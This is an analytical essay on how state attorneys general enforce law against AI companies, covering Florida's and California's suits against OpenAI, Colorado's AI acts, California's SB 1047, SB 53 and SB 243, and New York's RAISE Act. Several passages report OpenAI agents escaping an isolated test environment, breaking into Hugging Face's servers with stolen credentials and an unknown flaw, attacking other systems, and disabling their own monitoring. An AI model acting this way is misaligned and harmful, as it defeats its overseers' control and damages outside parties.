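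A company can still succeed in moving a state's suit to federal court. In August 2025 a federal judge refused to return Florida's suit against Snap, the maker of Snapchat, to state court. The judge also denied Florida a temporary injunction because the state's law on children's social media accounts was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025). Florida appealed, still arguing that the case belonged in state court (Minsky, *Fla. Urges 11th Circ. To Remand Snap Inc. Suit To State Court*, 2025).

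### Florida's ten counts

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Highlands County on June 1, 2026. Four of the ten counts allege violations of the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, covering unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices and the collection of children's data. The other six allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of the public.

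The counts differ in what Florida will have to prove. For deception, it must show that OpenAI made a statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to that consumer's detriment, and it points to OpenAI's advertising that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". For negligence, it must show that OpenAI's carelessness caused actual harm in Florida, including deaths. A bereaved family suing OpenAI for negligence would need much the same evidence, so Florida has little advantage as a state on that count.

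Florida seeks damages, an injunction and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation is willful even if the company only should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. If each child whose data OpenAI unlawfully collected counted as one violation, the penalties for 20,000 children could reach $200 million. If an entire advertising campaign counted as one violation, the penalty for it would be at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company that Florida values at over $850 billion.

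### Removal and return

Florida tried to prevent removal to federal court by suing only under Florida law and disclaiming any federal claim. But its count on children's data relies on a federal law, COPPA. Florida's statute treats a violation of certain other consumer protection laws as a violation of the statute itself, and the state alleges that OpenAI violated COPPA by collecting data from children under 13 without notifying their parents or getting parental consent.

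OpenAI removed the case to federal court on July 2. It argued that this one count brought the whole case there, and that applying COPPA to AI services raised a novel question, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. The case went to Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports Florida's reply that COPPA was only one of several theories behind its consumer protection claims. Florida called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and asked for its legal costs, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026).

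Cannon sent the case back to state court in September. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that the court had no jurisdiction over state consumer protection claims based on a violation of federal law, and that complete preemption did not apply. Complete preemption is a rare doctrine that treats a state-law claim as federal when a federal statute completely takes over the field. OpenAI can still argue in state court that COPPA displaces part of Florida's case, but that is a federal defense, which does not justify removal.

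The detour took about ten weeks. The ruling helps other attorneys general who want to use federal standards in state claims, but it does not bind other judges. A more cautious state could leave out the federal law and rely on its own rules about children's data, if it has any.

### The motion to halt new models

On September 28, soon after the case returned, Florida asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction against developing new models without independent safety guardrails. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida also wants the court to keep minors in the state off ChatGPT, and to stop the chatbot from using first-person language and prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. In its motion, Florida cites attacks by OpenAI's agents on outside systems as evidence of danger, including attacks on the AI company Hugging Face and a statistics portal for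 Australia's Medicare program. Florida also argues that OpenAI and Altman have publicly endorsed such an order and asked the government to restrain them.

Hunt had sought a similar order as a private citizen. OpenAI responded with arguments about injury and redress like those that had defeated Hunt's first complaint, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025). Florida does not have to overcome either argument to establish Article III standing, but it still has to justify the order. A Florida judge considering a temporary injunction normally asks whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether the harm would be irreparable, and whether the order would serve the public interest.

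The request to stop developing models is the weakest part of the motion. Florida did not seek this order in June, and most of its original allegations concern how OpenAI designs and markets ChatGPT for the public. A judge could forbid a misleading safety claim without restricting research. OpenAI, based in San Francisco, could also object that a county court in Florida should not control what it builds in California. The requests about advertising and children's data follow much more directly from the violations Florida alleges. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) still listed the motion as under deliberation in mid-November.

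### California and the Hugging Face intrusion

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, over the way it develops and tests models. The suit stems from a July incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived people about its safety and that developing such models without adequate safeguards is a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from the alleged misconduct. The FTC can no longer recover such profits through its ordinary injunction suits.

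The nuisance claim will test whether endangering the public is enough to count as a public nuisance. The intrusion itself harmed one company, which could sue on its own behalf, and California law requires a public nuisance to affect a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta therefore has to rely on the danger to everyone else. *People v. ConAgra* (2017) gives him some support. In that case, a California appeals court upheld an order making paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes before it poisoned more children. But that paint was already on the walls, while OpenAI can argue that harm from a future escape is only a possibility. Bonta will need evidence that the company's current practices make an escape likely.

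New Mexico has shown that a nuisance claim can succeed against a technology company. Tom's Hardware reports that the state kept its case against Meta in state court and, in August 2026, won a $567 million order to abate the nuisance, on top of a $375 million penalty. The case concerned harm to children already using Meta's platforms, so it resembles Florida's suit more than California's.

Bonta can support his deception claim by comparing OpenAI's promises about safety with what the company knew, so the claim does not depend on a future disaster. Some of his evidence comes from OpenAI's own reports, including its disclosure that internal agents had disabled their monitoring. Using these reports as evidence could discourage other developers from publishing their failures. A court could limit that effect by focusing on what OpenAI told customers before it disclosed the problems.

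OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. A judge may be persuaded that the problem is hard to avoid if every major lab has identified it, but that does not rebut the charge that OpenAI promised more safety than it delivered.

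### The other state suits

In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies in state court. The company's Character.AI service offers chatbots that play companions and fictional characters. Kentucky accused the company of exposing children to harm while presenting the service as safe.

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims and collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa added a separate count about testing autonomous agents. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. The suits were still pending in mid-November.

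Separate suits in separate courts give the states several chances to win, and one early loss would not bind the other states. The courts could also give OpenAI conflicting orders about the same product.

### Whether attorneys general represent residents well

In *Aggregate Litigation Goes Public* (2012), the law professor Margaret Lemos compared class actions with attorney general suits over residents' losses. In a class action for money, a judge checks that the lead plaintiffs and their lawyers represent the class adequately, members can usually opt out, and the judge must approve any settlement. These protections are often missing when an attorney general sues, yet the result can sometimes bar residents from suing over the same losses. Lemos argued that courts too readily assume that an attorney general represents all of these residents well, since the office must also consider other residents,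 its budget and the next election.

Florida's suit raises this concern because its negligence count covers damages suffered by the state "and its citizens". A family whose child died after using ChatGPT could have a claim worth far more than its share of a statewide settlement. The usual reply is that penalties and injunctions serve the state's own interest and do not affect private claims. But when a state seeks money for its residents' losses, federal antitrust law already offers a solution. Since 1976, it has required the state to notify residents and let them opt out, and a court must approve any settlement. State legislatures could require the same in AI cases.

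Hiring outside lawyers creates another conflict of interest. Lawyers from Keller Postman, a private mass-claims firm, signed Florida's complaint alongside the state's own attorneys, and the eight states that sued in October share counsel. Private firms often take such cases for a share of the recovery, which gives them a reason to prefer a large payment over changes to the product. But a small state could hardly fight OpenAI without help. In 2010, the California Supreme Court allowed these fee arrangements in public nuisance cases on the condition that government lawyers keep control, including over settlement. That safeguard works only if the government has enough experienced lawyers to overrule the firm.

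Politics probably influences the timing of these suits. Six of the eight states that sued on October 14 were due to elect an attorney general three weeks later. Florida was also due to elect one, and its attorney general, James Uthmeier, promoted the injunction motion in a video on X. Still, attorneys general from both parties have sued OpenAI, and the majority in *TransUnion* valued public enforcers' accountability to voters. The greater danger is that politicians will ignore some cases. A famous chatbot that harms children makes a better campaign issue than an obscure program that wrongly rejects tenants, even though the tenants are less likely to discover the harm and sue.

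States also vary in resources. California can investigate a leading AI developer with its own staff, while a small state may have only a few consumer protection lawyers to cover every industry. Sharing work helps, as the October suits show, and a company that changes its product for one state may find it easier to change it everywhere. But a small state has less leverage over an AI system that only its own residents use, and larger states have little reason to step in.

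Even a successful case may not compensate the people harmed. A civil penalty goes to the government, so New Mexico's $375 million penalty against Meta does not compensate the children the company harmed. Attorneys general can also ask for restitution, and Florida law lets a court waive a penalty if the company has already fully repaid the people it injured. Restitution works best for losses like a subscription fee. It is much harder to compensate a teenager for an addiction, or to find every applicant who lost an apartment because of a bad score.

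## Writing AI laws that only the attorney general can enforce

An attorney general who relies on a consumer protection statute must fit the facts to general words like "unfair". A legislature can instead write specific duties for AI companies and choose who enforces them. Colorado, California and New York have all passed AI laws that leave enforcement to the attorney general. Their drafters also had to decide whether someone must be harmed before the state can act, how large the penalty should be, whether a company gets a chance to fix its mistake, and what happens to claims that people could already bring.

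### Colorado's first AI act

In May 2024 Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed *Senate Bill 24-205*. It covered AI systems that make or substantially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance and other important services. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful unequal treatment or impact from using AI. Most companies that used them also had to assess the systems' effects every year.

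The state could act before anyone was harmed. The duty of care covered "reasonably foreseeable" risks, and a company that skipped its yearly assessment would have broken the law even if its system treated everyone fairly. The attorney general could also demand to see the assessment.

According to the Colorado Judicial Branch, the attorney general and county district attorneys can both enforce the state's Consumer Protection Act, and consumers can sue for damages. The 2024 act classed its violations as unfair trade practices under that statute, so without further wording all of them might have sued. The act therefore gave the attorney general "exclusive authority to enforce" it and expressly provided no basis for a private right of action (permission for individuals to sue) for violations of the act "or any other law". The last phrase matters because lawyers often use a breach of one statute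 to support a claim under another.

People kept their existing claims. A rejected applicant could still sue for discrimination under civil rights law, but could not win just by showing that the employer had skipped an assessment.

The act also gave companies some protection against the attorney general. If a company had followed the act's detailed requirements, a court would presume it had taken reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise. A company could also defeat the state's case by proving that it had found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it otherwise followed a recognized risk management framework. Neither protection applied to private discrimination suits, so in this respect the state would have had a harder case to win than a rejected applicant.

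### A lawsuit before the law took effect

The act never took effect. Legislators postponed its start date from February 1, 2026, to June 30. Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser had expressed reservations about it and warned of a "patchwork" of state rules, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Weiser in federal court. HR Dive reports that the company relied on the First Amendment, the commerce clause, and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantees of due process and equal protection. The Justice Department then moved to join the case, arguing that the act violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. The act did exempt using AI to widen an applicant pool to "increase diversity or redress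 historical discrimination".

Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked the court to suspend the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), and a magistrate judge granted the request on April 27. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars Weiser from enforcing the act or opening an investigation over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to make that request.

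In May, Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. xAI's suit partly explains why it is narrower, according to the National Law Review. The new act drops the duty of care and the annual assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. An employer, landlord or lender that lets an automated system influence an important decision must instead tell people beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role. The person can then ask the company to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The Justice Department's equal protection argument largely no longer applies, because the new act doesn't require companies to prevent disparities.

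In late November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave January 1, 2027 as the start date. But the April order also covers any law that replaced SB 24-205 in the same legislative session, as SB 26-189 did. If the order stands as written, the attorney general can never pursue violations from the new act's first weeks, or perhaps months. The order does not limit this protection to xAI.

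The enforcement clauses of the two acts differ as follows:

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Type of violation | Unfair trade practice | Deceptive trade practice |
| Chance to cure | A defense if the company found and fixed the violation itself and followed a recognized risk framework | 60 days after a notice from the attorney general, if a cure is possible; not required for knowing or repeated violations; expires January 1, 2030 |
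| Presumption of reasonable care | Yes | None, because there is no duty of care |
| Private suits over violations | None | No new right to sue |
| Existing private claims | Preserved | Preserved; developers and users of AI share liability for discrimination according to fault |

The new cure provision weakens companies' incentive to look for problems. The 2024 act rewarded testing because a company had to discover its own mistake to use the defense. Under the 2026 act, a company that breaks the law unknowingly can usually wait for the attorney general's letter and still avoid a penalty.

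The new act also overrides any part of the Consumer Protection Act that conflicts with the attorney general's exclusive enforcement. The override is necessary because that statute generally makes a business liable for damages when a deceptive trade practice injures someone, as Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 6-1-113* shows. But the new act preserves existing rights under the same statute, so an applicant whom an employer misled about its software can probably still sue over the deception, though not over a missing notice alone.

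### What 500 missing notices could cost

Suppose an employer uses a ranking system to reject 500 applicants in Colorado and never tells them about the system. Under the Consumer Protection Act, the civil penalty is up to $20,000 per violation, with a separate violation for "each consumer or transaction involved", according to FindLaw. Counsel Stack's 2026 text has the same rule. The maximum is therefore 500 × $20,000, or $10 million, though a judge could award far less. If the employer also failed to explain the rejections, the state could argue that it broke two provisions for each applicant, which would double the maximum to $20 million.

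This exposure is fairly new. A 2019 law raised the limit from $2,000 per violation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protection Act* summary. The older text in Justia's *2016 Colorado Revised Statutes* (2016) also capped the total for a related series of violations at $500,000, so the same employer would have risked a twentieth as much.

The chance to cure could eliminate the penalty. If the attorney general decides that a cure is possible, the employer might only have to send 500 late notices and offer human review. The applicants would learn what had happened, but someone else might already have the job. The attorney general could instead argue that an employer cannot cure a missing advance notice after the decision, or that 500 omissions are "repeated" violations, for which the act does not require a cure period.

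Business groups want a narrower reading. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asks on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for rules that limit "repeated" to systemic or uncorrected violations and give companies a year to comply after the rules become final. Weiser's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw objects that this promise does not bind future enforcement decisions, which is a reasonable concern because Weiser's term ends in January 2027.

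For 2026–27, the legislature gave Weiser's department $46,190 to implement the act, assuming it would need the equivalent of 0.4 more full-time employees. That is less than the maximum penalty for three missing notices. The department can also use its existing lawyers, but they have to handle Colorado's other consumer cases too.

### California's fight over enforcement before harm

In 2024, California's legislators debated whether the state should have to wait for an AI disaster before acting. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to write and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes such as mass casualties if their models cost more than $100 million to train.

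Before August 2024, the bill let the attorney general seek a civil penalty for any violation, even one that caused no harm. For a first violation, the maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later ones it was 30 percent. The bill allowed more drastic remedies, such as an order to shut down or delete a model, only for actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

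In a July letter to legislators, Anthropic objected to the early penalties. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions would work, so enforcing particular ones could burden developers without making anyone safer. It preferred to let developers write their own safety plans and hold them liable if a catastrophe occurred and their plan had been inadequate.

Wiener accepted part of this in August. Under the amended bill, the attorney general could collect the large penalty only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. The state could still ask for an injunction earlier, so Wiener's office said the change narrowed enforcement before harm but did not eliminate it. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposed the bill, called the amendments "window dressing".

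Supporters of earlier enforcement had a strong reply to Anthropic. Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and a developer whose model killed thousands of people might go bankrupt long before covering the damage. A penalty for ignoring a safety plan comes while the company can still pay and change course. Anthropic's argument was stronger against the bill's vaguer duties, since a developer could hardly know in advance what a court would call reasonable care.

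Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out expensive models regardless of how people used them. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

The August amendments show how a legislature can impose a requirement on the state that standing doctrine does not. The attorney general would have had to prove harm or an imminent threat to collect the main penalty, even in California's own courts.

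### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. If a company fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaches its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation without having to show that anyone was hurt.

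Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The endorsement was consistent with its earlier letter, because under the bill developers still choose their own precautions and the state mainly checks whether they follow what they published.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied the accusation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so all the group could do was urge that office to act. No court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53 so far.

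New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill also banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that legislators bring it closer to SB 53. The revised act drops the ban and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. According to AI Law Tracker, the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so New York has not yet been able to enforce it.

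An employer in Colorado could face $10 million in penalties for 500 missing notices, while a leading developer that published no safety framework might face only $1 million in California. The penalties differ because Colorado multiplies them by the number of consumers, while a missing framework may count as a single violation. Since $1 million is a small cost for such a developer, a published framework may matter more as evidence for a deception claim like the one in California's suit against OpenAI.

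### Letting injured chatbot users sue

California did allow private lawsuits under SB 243, its law on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Newsom signed it two weeks after SB 53. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. A person who suffers an "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

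"Injury in fact" is the federal courts' term for the harm that standing requires. A teenager who never got the reminders but suffered no ill effects would probably have no claim, even in state court. But a family whose child died can sue without waiting for the attorney general, and can keep any damages it wins. The attorney general can also seek up to $2,500 for each unlawful business practice under California's unfair competition law.

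Legislators had good reason to treat chatbot injuries differently from violations of developers' safety frameworks. Chatbot injuries usually have identifiable victims who can describe what happened to them. A developer that ignores its safety framework may endanger the public without injuring anyone, so a private right of action limited to injured people would add little to SB 53.

### The case for and against a single enforcer

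Supporters of exclusive enforcement can point to Illinois's biometric privacy law, which lets individuals sue even if the violation caused no other harm. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that a company could violate the law each time it scanned the same worker's fingerprint. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe its employees more than $17 billion. Illinois amended the law in 2024 to limit each person to one recovery. A lawyer working for a share of damages has little reason to ignore a technical violation, and a company may settle a weak case because it cannot risk losing. An attorney general can reserve large penalties for serious misconduct, build technical expertise, and issue rules that apply to everyone, whereas private suits may leave companies with conflicting rulings for years.

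Opponents of exclusive enforcement can point to Colorado, where the attorney general was the only official who could enforce the 2024 act and had expressed reservations about it. His agreement with xAI was enough to halt all enforcement, but it would not have stopped rejected applicants from suing if they had been allowed to. A future attorney general could also decline to enforce the new act while it remained law, and many violations are unlikely to get attention because the budget covers only 0.4 of an employee. An applicant who lost a job would not receive any of the civil penalty.

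The argument about opportunistic suits is strongest against laws that award fixed damages for harmless paperwork errors and much weaker against SB 243, which requires an injury. Legislatures can also limit damages, as Illinois did, or let individuals seek only an injunction. The discrimination claims that Colorado preserved also help some victims, but an applicant still has to prove discrimination, which is harder when the company didn't send the required notice.

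### Federal pressure

The Trump administration also opposes state AI laws. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order that created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge them. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 act. It also gave the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026 to identify "onerous" state laws for the task force, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* connects the Justice Department's intervention to this order and to the administration's legislative framework of March 2026.

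An executive order alone cannot override a state law. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, generally requires an act of Congress or a valid regulation based on one. Congress has been reluctant to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

The order therefore told the FTC, whose commissioners the president can now remove, to find a basis for preemption in existing law. The theory is that a state law requiring an AI model to alter truthful output forces the developer to deceive consumers, which Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids. The FTC proposed a policy statement in July 2026. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that it names Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

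Even a final policy statement would only express the agency's view, which a court would not have to accept. The theory also fits the newer laws badly. Colorado's 2026 act requires companies to explain how they used a system, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to publish documents and report incidents. None of these duties makes a model give a false answer. Companies could still argue that compulsory disclosures violate the First Amendment.

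Exclusive enforcement makes such challenges simpler, because an injunction against the attorney general stops all enforcement of the law against the company that wins it. Texas made its 2021 abortion law harder to challenge by letting only private individuals enforce it, so clinics struggled to find an official to sue. But courts do not always grant AI companies an injunction. xAI also sued Minnesota's attorney general in July 2026 over a law against AI tools that create fake nude images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The company has appealed.
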